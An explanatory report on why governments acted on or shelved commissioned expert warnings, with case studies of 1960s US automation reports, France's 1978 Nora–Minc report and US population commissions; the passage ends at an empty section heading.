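# Why some commissioned expert warnings to governments moved policy and others were shelved

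## What counts as a commissioned warning, and how to tell whether it was acted on

Governments often ask outside experts to study a danger and advise on it, but they act on only some of the advice. After riots in Detroit in 1967, President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission led by Otto Kerner, the governor of Illinois. The commission warned that the United States was dividing into two societies, one black and one white. Its report sold more than two million copies but changed no significant policy, according to the political scientist Jordan Tama's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011). The commission on the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 reported in July 2004, and Congress enacted its main proposal that same year, creating a single director of national intelligence, which President George W. Bush had at first opposed.

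A *commissioned warning* is a report that a government or legislature asked experts to write about a future harm. An *unsolicited warning* is one that nobody in office asked for, such as a scientific paper, an open letter, or a memorandum sent to a president. An unsolicited warning can lead to commissioned ones. For example, two chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and governments then ordered their own reports.

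Commissioned warnings and commissions overlap only partly. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama counts a panel as a commission only if Congress or the executive branch set it up, its members number at least two and do not all work for the government, it can advise but not decide, and its report is due within four years. This definition excludes panels of standing bodies such as the National Research Council, although governments order warnings from those too. Public inquiries mostly look backwards. *Public inquiries*, a study for the Institute for Government in London (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), describes investigations that ministers set up after a disaster or scandal, usually under a single judge. Such an inquiry contains a commissioned warning only so far as its members say what will go wrong next unless something changes.

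### Why governments appoint commissions

The Canadian political scientist Aucoin (1990), in *Contributions of Commissions of Inquiry to Policy Analysis*, gives three reasons for appointing a commission. It lets ministers postpone a decision without being criticized for doing nothing. It gives interest groups and the public a forum that the government does not directly control. It also produces official analysis that is independent, or at least looks independent, which a ministry's own analysts can rarely produce.

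Critics accuse legislators of using commissions for "blame avoidance", taking credit for a commission's work if the public likes it and disowning it if the public does not (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Commissions*, 2017). It is doubtful that commissions give politicians much cover. *Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (Miller and Reeves, 2017) reports four survey experiments in which people approved of a president just as much when he acted alone as when he handed the matter to a commission. But politicians may also want the delay a commission brings, and the experiments did not measure its value to them.

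A commission created for cynical reasons can still lead to reform. In January 2004 the weapons inspector David Kay told Congress that he had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Within days Bush created a commission on intelligence failures, led by former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman. In Tama's account, he did so mainly to defuse the pressure in an election year. A *New York Times* editorial suggested that the commission's report was not worth publishing, but its 74 proposals led to a new national security branch in the FBI and a new national security division in the Justice Department.

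A commission can also surprise the president who appointed it. He chooses the members, but they come from both parties, have their own reputations to protect, and publish their findings. Many have retired from politics and need nothing more from him. The Kerner commissioners embarrassed Johnson by implying that his social programs were failing. The Scranton Commission, which Richard Nixon appointed after campus protests, called the killing of student protesters "unnecessary, unwarranted and inexcusable". Its members also declared that a nation driven to use weapons of war on its young people was "on the edge of chaos". History News Network's *Why the Cynics Are Wrong About Presidential Commissions* describes that statement as a direct affront to Nixon.

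The president decides whether to act on a presidential advisory committee's public report, but the U.S. Code requires him or his delegate to tell Congress within a year what he proposes to do or give reasons for doing nothing. Congress usually does not have to respond to its own commissions. In Britain, the Inquiries Act 2005 does not require ministers to respond to an inquiry's recommendations or even acknowledge its findings. The Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries* describes this gap as widely criticised.

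### Five steps of uptake

*Uptake* is how far a warning changed what a government did. Five steps are enough to place most cases:

1. No reply: officials receive the report and leave it unanswered.
2. Acknowledgement: a minister thanks the experts, or accepts their findings "in principle", and nothing else changes.
3. Partial adoption: the government carries out some of the recommendations, often the smaller ones, and drops the central one.
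4. Law or budget: the central recommendation gets a statute, money or a standing body.
5. Sustained implementation: the money still flows and the body still works after the officials who started it have left.

A government has *shelved* a warning if it commissioned and received the report but went no further than step 2, so that no law, budget or standing body resulted. The Kerner report counts as shelved even though it sold two million copies, because sales measure publicity rather than government action.

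The steps matter because a report can stall at any of them. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, treats getting on the agenda, adoption and implementation as distinct phases with different obstacles. Counting adopted recommendations is simpler, but it gives a new leaflet the same weight as a new law. One British inquiry made such a count and found that governments had adopted 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations from earlier inquiries.

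Commissioned warnings start with one advantage. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry et al. followed social science research through a similar series of stages, from no transmission to application, and found that the main barrier was the first step, passing the results on. A commissioned warning gets past this barrier by design because someone in office is waiting for the report, while the writer of an unsolicited warning still has to find a reader.

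Placing a case at step 4 also requires showing that the warning caused the law, not just that it came first. Tama's treatment of the Robb–Silberman reforms is a good model. He established that the White House had not considered overhauls on that scale before the report, and that the FBI's director opposed the change to his bureau. He then asked officials, and several told him that nothing would have happened without the commission. Officials' memories are weak evidence by themselves, but these agree with the sequence of events, and one of the officials came from the FBI, which had resisted the change.

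### What to ask of each warning

Political scientists usually explain a shelved inquiry by saying that powerful people worked to undermine it. *Left on the shelf* (Stark, 2020) tested that explanation on inquiries in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain and found several others. So it helps to ask the same questions about every warning: how its authors framed it, what channel it took, when it arrived, whether anyone could check it in time, and what the remedy cost.

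*Framing* is the choice of what kind of problem to present a danger as. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) gives the example of tobacco, which has been described as a source of jobs and tax revenue, a legal product that adults may choose, and an epidemic. Each description points to a different ministry and a different remedy. Framing can also affect whether legislators pay attention. Signé cites a 2024 study by the political scientist Daniel Schiff, which found that public discussion of AI on social media moved the attention of members of Congress when it was about the economics of AI, but not its ethics.

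The *channel* is the route from the experts to the person able to decide, including the office responsible for the problem afterwards. The Robb–Silberman report had a short channel: Bush ordered every agency head to explain to his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, how the agency would carry out each proposal, and she met them repeatedly over the following months. By contrast, the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire in London took seven years, during which Britain had five prime ministers and the sponsoring department had seven secretaries of state, so the report went to different people from those who had asked for it.

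### Timing and the policy window

The standard account of timing comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams running through a government more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials notice that something is wrong, often because of a disaster or a sudden change in a statistic. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions, sometimes for years and sometimes with a different problem in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. The three meet for short periods, called *policy windows*, most of which close before anyone uses them. During a window, people are paying attention to a problem, a workable remedy exists, and those in power have both the motive and the opportunity to adopt it.

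A remedy usually has to exist before a shock draws attention to the problem, because remedies take years to develop and attention shifts within weeks. According to Kingdon, a remedy survives among specialists if it looks technically feasible, fits their values, has tolerable costs, seems acceptable to the public and stands a reasonable chance with elected politicians. Commissioners who present a finished proposal just after a shock are therefore in a far better position than those who describe the danger and ask for more study. However, Signé cites work by Thomas Birkland showing that whether a disaster creates an opportunity for policy change depends on the policy field, particularly on whether organised groups are ready to use it.

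The idea of a policy window is too easy to apply, because once a law has passed, anyone can say that a window must have been open. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis work within Kingdon's framework, but in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* they concede that critics fault its users for failing to define and measure its main concepts consistently. The concept explains a decision only if there is evidence of the window from before the decision, such as a draft remedy already in circulation or a change of government that brought in ministers who wanted it.

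### Whether anyone could check it

*Falsifiability* is whether a warning specifies what people would observe, and by when, if it were wrong. The invented sentence "Automation will push unemployment above 10 percent by the end of 1970" gives a quantity and a date, so anyone with the official statistics could check it in early 1971. "Automation will transform the world of work," also invented, gives neither, and no figures could count against it. The Kerner commissioners' claim that the nation was "moving toward two societies" is closer to the second example. It gives a direction but no measure or deadline, so a reader who looks at incomes and one who looks at where families live could reach opposite verdicts in the same year. A whole commission will presumably also agree to a direction more readily than to a number.

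Even the exact sentence can be checked only when the harm arrives, so a minister also needs an *interim test*, an observation available before the predicted harm that should already differ if the warning is right. For the invented forecast, that might be the unemployment rate in 1966 and 1967 among workers in the industries that automated first. If that rate had not changed, the minister would have had a reason to doubt the rest of the forecast.

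### What the remedy cost

A rival explanation is that governments adopt cheap remedies and refuse expensive ones, whatever the warning says and however well it is written. Kingdon's condition of tolerable cost lends this some support, and so does the 2010 commission on the federal deficit. It proposed large spending cuts and tax increases, and neither Congress nor President Barack Obama adopted the plan. Tama remarks that such proposals were bound to meet passionate opposition because they affected everyone's standard of living, whereas reorganising a security agency does not.

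But in the early 1980s a commission under Alan Greenspan helped Congress and President Ronald Reagan agree on a rescue of Social Security that raised payroll taxes and, eventually, the retirement age. These measures were costly, but the pension system faced a shortfall within months or years, whereas in 2010, Tama writes, there was no sense of crisis about the deficit. The comparison is imperfect, since only 11 of the 18 members backed the 2010 plan. Still, it shows that whether a cost seems tolerable depends on how near the danger looks. The cost explanation can therefore become circular, because any remedy that was adopted can be counted as affordable after the fact. A fair test needs cost estimates from before the decision, and ideally two warnings on the same subject whose remedies cost about the same.

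### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

A different tradition starts from how recipients see the advice. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied how scientific information reaches decision makers in water management, farming, fisheries and El Niño forecasting. They concluded that it needs three attributes. *Salience* means that the information is relevant to a choice the recipient faces at the time, so it can fail by coming too early or too late. *Credibility* means that the recipient finds the science plausible and technically adequate. *Legitimacy* means that the recipient thinks the process was fair and took account of the right people's interests. Most later writers cite the 2003 version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, which rests on more than 30 case studies according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper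 on eruption warnings.

A report must reach a threshold on each attribute, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had plenty of science behind it, but the parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions its scientists had chosen. Strengthening one attribute can also weaken another. Involving officials makes the experts more likely to answer the right question, but it also makes the science look politically tainted. Because each audience judges these attributes for itself, the same report can be credible to a health ministry and illegitimate to a parliament.

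Commissions have an unusual mixture of salience, credibility and legitimacy. The request itself gives them some salience. Tama finds that their influence usually comes from their independence, the stature of their members and agreement across parties, rather than from technical expertise. He calls this political credibility, though Cash and colleagues would probably count most of it as legitimacy. People also trust forecasters more once their earlier forecasts have come true, a kind of credibility that cannot be arranged in advance.

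### Acted on, and right

Uptake measures a warning's influence, which is separate from whether the warning was right. A warning counts as right if the harm came, or would have come without the remedy. Governments have acted on both right and wrong warnings, and have shelved both.

| | Acted on | Shelved, or ignored if unsolicited |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Ozone: the warnings that began in 1974 and led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987 | The Hart–Rudman Commission's warning in January 2001 of a direct attack on American soil |
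| Wrong | Swine flu: the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a pandemic that never came | *The Triple Revolution*: an unsolicited memorandum to President Johnson in 1964, predicting that automation would break the link between jobs and income |

Judging advisers only by whether governments acted on their warnings would rank the swine flu scientists of 1976 above the Hart–Rudman commissioners. The classifications are also less fixed than they look. The Hart–Rudman report went from shelved to acted on after the September 11 attacks, when senators built a new department on its main proposal. And the swine flu scientists warned that a pandemic was possible, so the lack of one that winter does not strictly prove them wrong.

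The left-hand column is harder to fill in. When a government acts and no harm follows, the warning may have been a *false alarm*, meaning the harm would not have come even if the government had done nothing. Or the case may be an example of the *preparedness paradox*, in which successful prevention removes the evidence that prevention was needed. The year 2000 computer problem has no cell in the table because people still argue over which of the two it was. The most useful evidence usually comes from places that received the same warning and did much less about it.

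## Automation: the 1960s warnings in Washington and the 1978 report in Paris

According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, American unemployment reached 7.1 percent in May 1961, just after a ten-month recession. Many people blamed machines. *Time* had run an article called "The Automation Jobless" that February. *Automation Anxiety* (Akst 2013) recounts that two years later *Life* photographed a new machine tool, the Milwaukee-Matic, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. Unemployment fell slowly and was still around 5.5 percent at the start of 1964. *Confronting Automation* (McGee) describes an "automation panic" among the press and the public.

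President Lyndon Johnson received two reports on automation. A group of activists and intellectuals sent him one uninvited in March 1964, and a commission that Congress had created at his request delivered the other in February 1966. The two groups disagreed about what machines were doing to jobs but asked for some of the same remedies.

### The Triple Revolution memorandum

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent its memorandum with a letter dated March 22, 1964. W. H. Ferry of the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a research institute in Santa Barbara, handled the correspondence. More than thirty people signed the printed version, including the chemist and peace campaigner Linus Pauling, the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin, the socialist leader Norman Thomas, the *Scientific American* publisher Gerard Piel, the Detroit auto worker James Boggs, and two young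 leaders of Students for a Democratic Society, Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin. Only a handful were economists, and the best known of them, Gunnar Myrdal of Sweden, added a note that he agreed broadly but "not entirely".

The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and production. The signers gave most of their space to production, which they saw being changed by *cybernation*, their term for the combination of the computer with the automated self-regulating machine. They reasoned that most people in an industrial economy get the right to consume by holding a job, so wages also supply the demand that keeps factories busy. If machines can produce almost without limit while needing less and less labor, the people they replace lose their wages, fall back on small welfare payments and buy less. Factories then stand partly idle although people still need the goods, and more workers lose their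 jobs.

Most economists answered that the government could raise demand by cutting taxes or spending more, and the country had plenty of schools, homes and roads to build. The signers agreed that these needs were real but doubted that an economy which hands out income through jobs could ever turn them into purchasing power fast enough. They estimated that national output had to rise by $30 billion a year, roughly 5 percent, just to keep unemployment from growing, and by another $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. They expected the task to get harder every year.

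So they asked for an "unqualified commitment" to give every individual and family an adequate income as a matter of right, replacing unemployment insurance, relief and the rest of the welfare system. They did not estimate what this would cost. For the transition they wanted 100,000 more teachers trained each year, up to a million low-cost homes a year, public works costing at least $2 billion a year, higher taxes on excess profits, and democratic planning agencies at every level of government. They also wanted government to use its licensing power to regulate the speed of cybernation. Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald objected in a footnote that the public works and housing were better suited to the old economy of scarcity than to the coming economy of abundance.

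Lee White, an assistant special counsel to the president, replied to the memorandum on April 6. He thanked the committee for its "completely fresh look", listed what Johnson was already doing about poverty and defense cuts, and promised that officials would give the proposals thoughtful consideration. He also mentioned that the president had asked Congress for a commission on technological change. The memorandum did not change the administration's program.

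The memorandum did not prompt the commission, which followed soon after. Johnson (1964), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, proposed the commission on March 9, nearly two weeks before the signers wrote. The U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution*, a record of its hearings, indicates that related bills had been before Congress since 1963. In their covering letter, the signers mentioned the planned commission and predicted that it would fall short.

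### Could anyone check the memorandum?

The signers gave no date or quantity, such as an unemployment rate, for their main claim. They expected drastic change "in the very near future", and unprecedented disorder if the country did not adopt policies like theirs, but wrote that no responsible observer would try to describe the exact pace of cybernation. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned of 10 to 20 percent unemployment within one to five years, as cited in *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), from Senator Sanders's office.

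The signers also questioned the official count of about 4 million unemployed. It left out people who had stopped looking for work, and the signers put the true figure above 8 million. They were right about the omission, but their argument also meant that a reader could attribute a fall in the official rate to more people giving up the search for work.

The smaller claims in *The Triple Revolution* were easier to test. The memorandum claimed that unemployment among Black Americans could not be expected to drop substantially, that private industry outside services had almost stopped creating jobs, and that automation might soon end job creation in services too. Early in 1967 Johnson reported that the economy had added almost 9 million jobs in six years, and that unemployment among Black men had fallen from nearly 12 percent to less than 5. Part of that improvement came before the memorandum,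 but Johnson's commissioners found that Black workers, the young and the unskilled also gained more than proportionately from job growth during 1965. Discouraged workers who stop looking for work can lower the unemployment rate, but they cannot explain a rise in the number of jobs.

An even better interim test was under way, although the signers did not present it as one. In February 1964, less than a month before they wrote, Johnson had signed a large tax cut. If weak demand was causing the unemployment, the cut should have reduced it within a year or two, but if machines were making workers unnecessary, the extra spending should have raised output without adding many jobs. Unemployment was already falling before the big increase in spending on the Vietnam War. From 1965 the war added to demand and took young men out of the civilian labor force, so the last part of the fall is weaker evidence.

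### The commission and its answer

Congress approved the commission on August 5, 1964, and Johnson signed the law two weeks later. He appointed the members in December, and from January 1965 they met for two days a month. Howard Bowen, an economist and president of the University of Iowa, was chairman. The other 13 included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, Whitney Young of the National Urban League, a civil rights organization, and three union leaders, among them Walter Reuther of the auto workers. The business members were Edwin Land of Polaroid, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, Philip Sporn of American Electric Power and Thomas Watson of IBM, who took no responsibility for any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them. A committee of cabinet secretaries and agency heads advised the commission. Its members had much more legitimacy, in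 the previous section's sense, than the signers of the memorandum, who came mostly from the left and the peace movement.

In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress rejected outright the view that a glut of productivity was about to make paid work obsolete. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2 percent a year since. The commission considered this a substantial increase but not a sharp break, and it expected no such break in the next decade. Much of the acceleration was on farms. Without agriculture, the rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 percent.

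The commissioners also asked how quickly an invention could affect the economy. One of their consultants, Frank Lynn, had traced 20 major innovations and found that the average time from a basic discovery to a commercial product was about 37 years before 1920 and about 14 after 1945. The commissioners added perhaps another five years before the effect on the economy became large. Most inventions that could matter by 1975 therefore had to be in visible commercial development already, where anyone could look for them. A writer who previewed the commission's evidence made a similar check in an exchange in The New York Review of Books. Of 36 industries studied, 16 showed no likely use for computers, and the only use mentioned for another six was office work.

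The commissioners reasoned that unemployment rises unless output grows as fast as the labor force and output per worker-hour combined, less the yearly decline in hours worked. They expected the labor force to grow by about 1.9 percent a year and productivity by about 2.8, while hours fell by 0.3 or 0.4. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4 percent a year to hold unemployment steady, which is close to the memorandum's estimate. The two groups disagreed about whether the economy could grow that fast. The commissioners pointed out that output had grown by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year since 1960, and that unemployment had fallen. They blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on "passive public policy".

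The commissioners did not consider the matter settled, however. The American economy had seldom sustained growth above 3.5 percent, so the growth they called for had no precedent in the country's history. They also argued that, even if weak demand determined how many people were unemployed, technology helped determine which people, places and industries suffered. Coal miners in isolated towns and workers leaving the farms had suffered badly, and the commissioners wanted government to share the cost.

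For people who could not find work even in a good economy, *Technology and the American Economy* proposed that the government become the employer of last resort. The commission asked for an initial $2 billion for a five-year program to create about 500,000 full-time public service jobs in places such as hospitals, schools and parks. For people who could not or should not work, it recommended a floor under family income and asked Congress to study a *negative income tax*. A family with little income would receive money from the Treasury instead of paying tax, and the payment would fall by less than a dollar for each extra dollar the family earned. Cost estimates ran from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending on the height of the floor. The commission justified the idea by the country's wealth and wrote that it did not come from fear of technology.

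The compromises needed for unanimity left members on both sides dissatisfied. Reuther and the two other union members, joined by Young and the business consultant Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, regretted that the report lacked a tone of urgency. Sporn and Haggerty complained that it undervalued what technology had done for living standards. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the members had reached agreement by avoiding the most relevant questions. He imagined a commission on horses in 1907 that noted decades of rising horse employment and recommended measures to sustain demand. Trucks and tractors then replaced the horses, and no amount of deficit spending could have saved their jobs. He did not predict the same fate for people, but he argued that machines might weaken workers' bargaining position and shift income to the owners of capital even if total demand stayed high, a possibility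 the commissioners had hardly discussed.

The commissioners were closer to right than the memorandum on the points that can be checked. Productivity growth slowed in the following decade instead of accelerating. Unemployment rose above 8 percent in 1975, but during a recession that followed an oil shock. The reviewer's worry looks more justified over a longer period. Akst cites a finding that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64, after inflation, fell by 28 percent between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 percent for men without a high school diploma. Trade, immigration and the entry of women into the workforce also contributed, so automation does not explain the whole decline.

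### What Johnson did with it

The law created the commission at an anxious time, but the economy was booming when the members delivered their report. The Conversable Economist puts unemployment at about 5.0 percent in August 1964 and 3.8 percent in February 1966. The commissioners' own figures were 5.1 percent when the law passed and 4.0 percent as they finished writing. Unemployment had begun to fall even before the law was signed, and Mitchell (2024) quotes Johnson boasting at the signing ceremony that it was already below 5 percent. In his introduction, Bowen acknowledged that people had begun to worry about inflation instead, but insisted that the issues were as urgent as they had been a year before.

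No law created the 500,000 jobs. The commissioners had also wanted a wholly federal employment service and two years of free education after high school, and got neither. Holmes (2024), in *Chasing policies, chasing jobs, chasing automation*, a review of Jerry Prout's history of the debate, notes that by 1966 the country's attention had moved to Vietnam and inflation. On the definition used here, the report was shelved, though it did support one policy Johnson was already pursuing. The members considered adequate total demand the most important condition for adjusting to new technology, and the administration had been working toward that since the tax cut of 1964. The proposals that would have required something new of Johnson were not adopted.

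Cost, rather than timing, might explain why the proposals failed. Both groups asked for about $2 billion a year to start public employment, and neither got it, although unemployment was different at the time of each request. This seems to count against timing, but the comparison is weak because the memorandum also proposed a guaranteed income without estimating its cost and came from people to whom the White House owed nothing. Better evidence comes from 1971, when unemployment was near 6 percent and Congress passed the Emergency Employment Act, which paid for public service jobs even though they had not become cheaper. There is no good reason to credit the commission with that law, but its passage suggests that the 1966 proposal needed higher unemployment to succeed.

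The minimum income proposal lasted longer, probably because its supporters could present it as a remedy for poverty. Newspapers featured it prominently. *Guaranteed Incomes Plan In U.S* (1966), an Associated Press story in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, opened with a guarantee of $3,000 for every American family, although the commissioners had asked Congress only for "serious study" of a negative income tax. According to the story, Johnson's economic report had called the idea worthy of study a month earlier, so here too the White House had acted first, but it did not go much further. Califano, a former Johnson aide, recalled in *Oral History Transcript* (1989) that "in a perfect world" they would have created a negative income tax or some minimum payment. Instead, the administration proposed higher Social Security benefits, which were then outside the budget and did not add to the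 deficit.

In January 1968 Johnson appointed another commission, under the railroad chairman Ben Heineman, to study income maintenance for two years, according to the Social Security Administration's *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968*. That timetable put any decision well past the 1968 election. In November 1969 the commission proposed a universal negative income tax to President Richard Nixon, who had already put forward a narrower plan. Nixon's plan passed the House but failed in the Senate.

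The commission also lacked any single department that stood to gain much if the whole program succeeded, although the Department of Labor had lent the members offices and half the cabinet sat on the advisory committee. The 20 numbered points in the commission's summary covered schools, housing codes, pension rights, river pollution and a development role for the Federal Reserve banks.

### The Nora–Minc report

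In December 1976, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing commissioned a report on computers from Simon Nora, a senior finance official who had already written an influential report on state-owned companies. Nora worked with Alain Minc, a finance inspector still in his twenties. They delivered *L'informatisation de la société* in January 1978, and it became a bestseller when the government's publishing house released it that spring. Daniel Bell later wrote the introduction to the American edition, *The Computerization of Society*.

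Giscard had asked how France should promote and control the spread of computing. Nora and Minc answered largely in terms of national independence, and French officials had reasons to listen. In 1964 the American company General Electric had bought control of Bull, the leading French computer maker. Around the same time, the US government had held up exports of powerful computers that France wanted for its nuclear weapons program. Charles de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a program to build a national computer industry. By 1976 the plan's state-backed manufacturer had merged with a company linked to the American firm Honeywell.

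Nora and Minc argued that the contest had moved beyond building computers. Computing and telecommunications were merging, and they coined the word *télématique* for the combination. IBM already dominated the computer market, and they expected it to become an operator of networks, including satellites, with the power to set technical standards for everyone else. They also worried that if the French had to consult American data banks, Americans would decide how to organize the knowledge on which French people relied. They wanted the state to speed up the development of public networks, defend common standards, build French data banks and create a ministry of communications to coordinate telecommunications, broadcasting and the space agency.

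Nora and Minc also warned about jobs, more precisely than the Triple Revolution memorandum had. They wrote that new systems might allow banks and insurance companies to cut their staff by up to 30 percent over ten years. By 1988, nothing like a 30 percent cut had occurred in French banking. Their warning can be partly defended because it described what the technology would permit, and employers need not use every saving available to them. They treated unemployment as a race between the jobs that productivity destroyed and the markets that a more competitive France could win. In their view, refusing to computerize would lose those markets as well, so they used the prospect of lost jobs as another argument for computerizing quickly.

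Technical work on the Minitel began well before Giscard commissioned their report. The Minitel was a small screen and keyboard that the telephone administration lent to subscribers free of charge. They used it to reach Télétel, a service for looking up phone numbers, booking trains, checking bank accounts and exchanging messages. A public research center in Rennes had been developing ways to send text to television screens since the early 1970s, and engineers showed a prototype terminal in Paris in 1977. Transpac, the data network that later carried the traffic, was already under construction and opened at the end of 1978.

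Gérard Théry, who had run the telecommunications directorate since 1974, had his own reasons for the project. He was spending heavily to modernize the telephone network, and the manufacturers who supplied it would need new orders once everyone had a phone. An electronic directory would also save the growing cost of printing paper ones and encourage people to use the lines. In late 1978 the government approved the directory and a trial of Télétel. The telephone administration tested the directory in Saint-Malo in 1980 and the wider service in Vélizy, near Paris, in 1981, then extended both across the country.

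By the test Tama applied to the Robb–Silberman reforms, the report did not produce the Minitel, because officials were already considering it and had built part of it. Nora and Minc made telematics a subject for presidents and newspapers, which must have helped Théry when he asked ministers for approval, but the free terminal was the telephone administration's idea. The case that the report led to the Agence de l'informatique is stronger. The government set up this public agency in 1979 to spread the use of computers, and a later government closed it within a decade. No government created the ministry of communications as Nora and Minc conceived it, and telecommunications stayed in the same administration as the post office until 1991.

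The Socialists replaced Théry after taking power in 1981 but kept his project, Télétel. About 9 million terminals were in use at its height in the 1990s, and the service ran until June 2012. Théry's directorate had engineers, income from telephone bills and its own use for the terminals, so Télétel could continue even if everyone forgot why the president had asked for a report.

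## Population: reports to American presidents and Chinese leaders, 1959 to 1980

Around 1960 the world's population passed three billion and was growing by nearly 2 percent a year, because death rates in poor countries had fallen quickly while birth rates stayed high. Demographers measure childbearing by the *total fertility rate*, the number of children an average woman would have in her lifetime at current birth rates. If the rate stays at about 2.1, known as *replacement level*, and nobody migrates, a population eventually stops growing. Over the next two decades American presidents and Chinese leaders received reports warning that fertility was too high. These warnings resembled each other much more than the automation reports had, but governments responded to them very differently.

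### Eisenhower's refusal and Johnson's reversal

Late in 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower appointed a committee under William Draper, an investment banker and former general, to review American military aid. The committee went beyond its brief. In July 1959, according to Time's *The Birth-Control Issue*, it recommended that the United States help countries slow their population growth if they asked. It argued that aid could not raise living standards where population grew as fast as output.

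Eisenhower answered in December, when a reporter asked him. By then the American Catholic bishops had condemned the use of public money for birth control abroad, and the press was pushing Senator John F. Kennedy, a Catholic who hoped to become president, to take a side. Eisenhower said he could hardly imagine a less proper subject for government. He said that it had a religious meaning for large denominations and that other countries could ask professional groups for help. As long as he was in office, birth control was "not our business". Many Democrats agreed. In a column, Eleanor Roosevelt also called it unwise for any administration to give aid for birth control (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers, 1959).

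The Draper Committee had presented population growth as an economic problem, but Eisenhower treated it as a religious one and therefore somebody else's responsibility. Cost does not explain his refusal, since the committee asked only that Washington respond to requests, and he did not mention money.

Six years later President Lyndon Johnson accepted much the same advice. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *1965* (2015), he ranked population growth second only to peace among the world's problems, and told the United Nations that less than $5 spent on population control was worth $100 invested in economic growth. In 1967 Congress set aside $35 million of foreign aid for population programs. Eisenhower had also changed his mind, and Time reported that he explained why in an 800-word letter to a senator. Time's *About-Face on Birth Control* describes him as honorary co-chairman of a Planned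 Parenthood organization.

Several things had changed since 1959. The contraceptive pill had gone on sale in 1960, giving officials a better remedy to offer. Bad harvests in India in 1965 and 1966 forced Washington to ship very large amounts of grain there. The historian Hoff (2010), in *Kick That Population Commission in the Ass*, recounts that Johnson told an aide he would not throw away foreign aid on countries that refused to deal with their own population problems. Draper had also kept campaigning, and by 1965 he chaired a lobbying group, the Population Crisis Committee. Hoff credits the 1959 report with helping to spur federal action, which is plausible, but after six years of lobbying it is hard to separate the report's influence from Draper's own.

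### Nixon asks for a commission

John D. Rockefeller 3rd, a philanthropist who had founded a population research institute, wanted Johnson to appoint a formal commission. Johnson's staff instead set up an internal committee, which in November 1968 called for larger programs. On July 18, 1969, Richard Nixon sent Congress the first presidential message on population, calling population growth "one of the most serious challenges to human destiny". He asked for a commission and a national goal of providing family planning within five years to everyone who wanted it but could not afford it. Federal spending on birth control was then $64 million a year, and Time put the increase at $150 million after five years. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, said that the commission "cannot begin work too soon" (Ford (1969), in *Statement by Rep. Gerald R. Ford*).

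Nixon's staff also had tactical reasons for wanting a commission. Hoff quotes an aide, Chester Finn, who thought it would give the president the upper hand while "absorbing much of the political animosity that 'population' creates". Finn also wanted to take the initiative away from Joseph Tydings, a Democratic senator who was promoting family planning. The timing was odd, because the birth rate had fallen in 12 years from one of the highest ever recorded in the country to the lowest, as Resources' *Room for How Many More* pointed out. Officials expected it to rise again once the baby boomers started families.

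Nixon signed the law creating the commission on March 16, 1970. In December he signed the Family Planning Services and Population Research Act, which he said completed the legislation he had requested (Nixon, 1970, *Statement on Signing the Family Planning Services and Population Research Act*). In Hoff's judgment, Congress consistently underfunded the programs, but the most popular remedy had become law more than a year before the commissioners reported, which left them with the harder ones.

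### What the commissioners recommended

Rockefeller chaired the 24-member Commission on Population Growth and the American Future, which included four members of Congress, several economists, a labor leader, two students and two women who listed their occupation as housewife. On March 27, 1972, he transmitted its report, *Population and the American Future*, which concluded that further population growth would bring the country no substantial benefits and that the country should gradually stabilize its population by voluntary means.

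The commissioners projected that the American population would reach about 350 million in a hundred years if families had two children on average, and would approach a billion if they had three. Even with two children per family and no immigration, it would keep growing for about 70 years, because the baby boom had produced so many future parents. Demographers call this *population momentum*. It made the warning hard to act on, since any benefit from a decision in 1972 would arrive long after everyone who made it had left office. The commissioners knew this, writing that population "lacks the dramatic event" that moves people to act, and they rejected talk of an emergency.

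The members disagreed about what kind of problem population growth was. Some saw it mainly as the result of many couples being unable to control how many children they had. Others emphasized racial and sexual inequality, and a third group was most concerned about the environment. They settled on recommendations that all three groups could accept, so they never gave the president one shared reason to act.

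The commissioners' central remedy was to prevent unwanted births. They estimated that perhaps one recent birth in six was unwanted or at least unplanned, and that preventing these would have brought the country about halfway to replacement level, according to Resources' *Report on Population*. They asked for more research on contraception and an end to legal restrictions on it, and urged states to let minors receive contraceptive information and services. With five members dissenting, they also recommended that states liberalize their abortion laws along the lines of New York's, which allowed abortion on request, but said abortion should not be a primary means of controlling fertility.

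These were among 47 recommendations, which ranged from child care to housing and population statistics. Hoff found that Rockefeller, worried that one subject would crowd out the rest, wanted to release the report in three parts, while the White House wanted a single document. The cover of the paperback edition, Signet's *Population and the American Future*, bore out his worry by advertising "the controversy" over abortion on request.

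### The election year or the recommendations?

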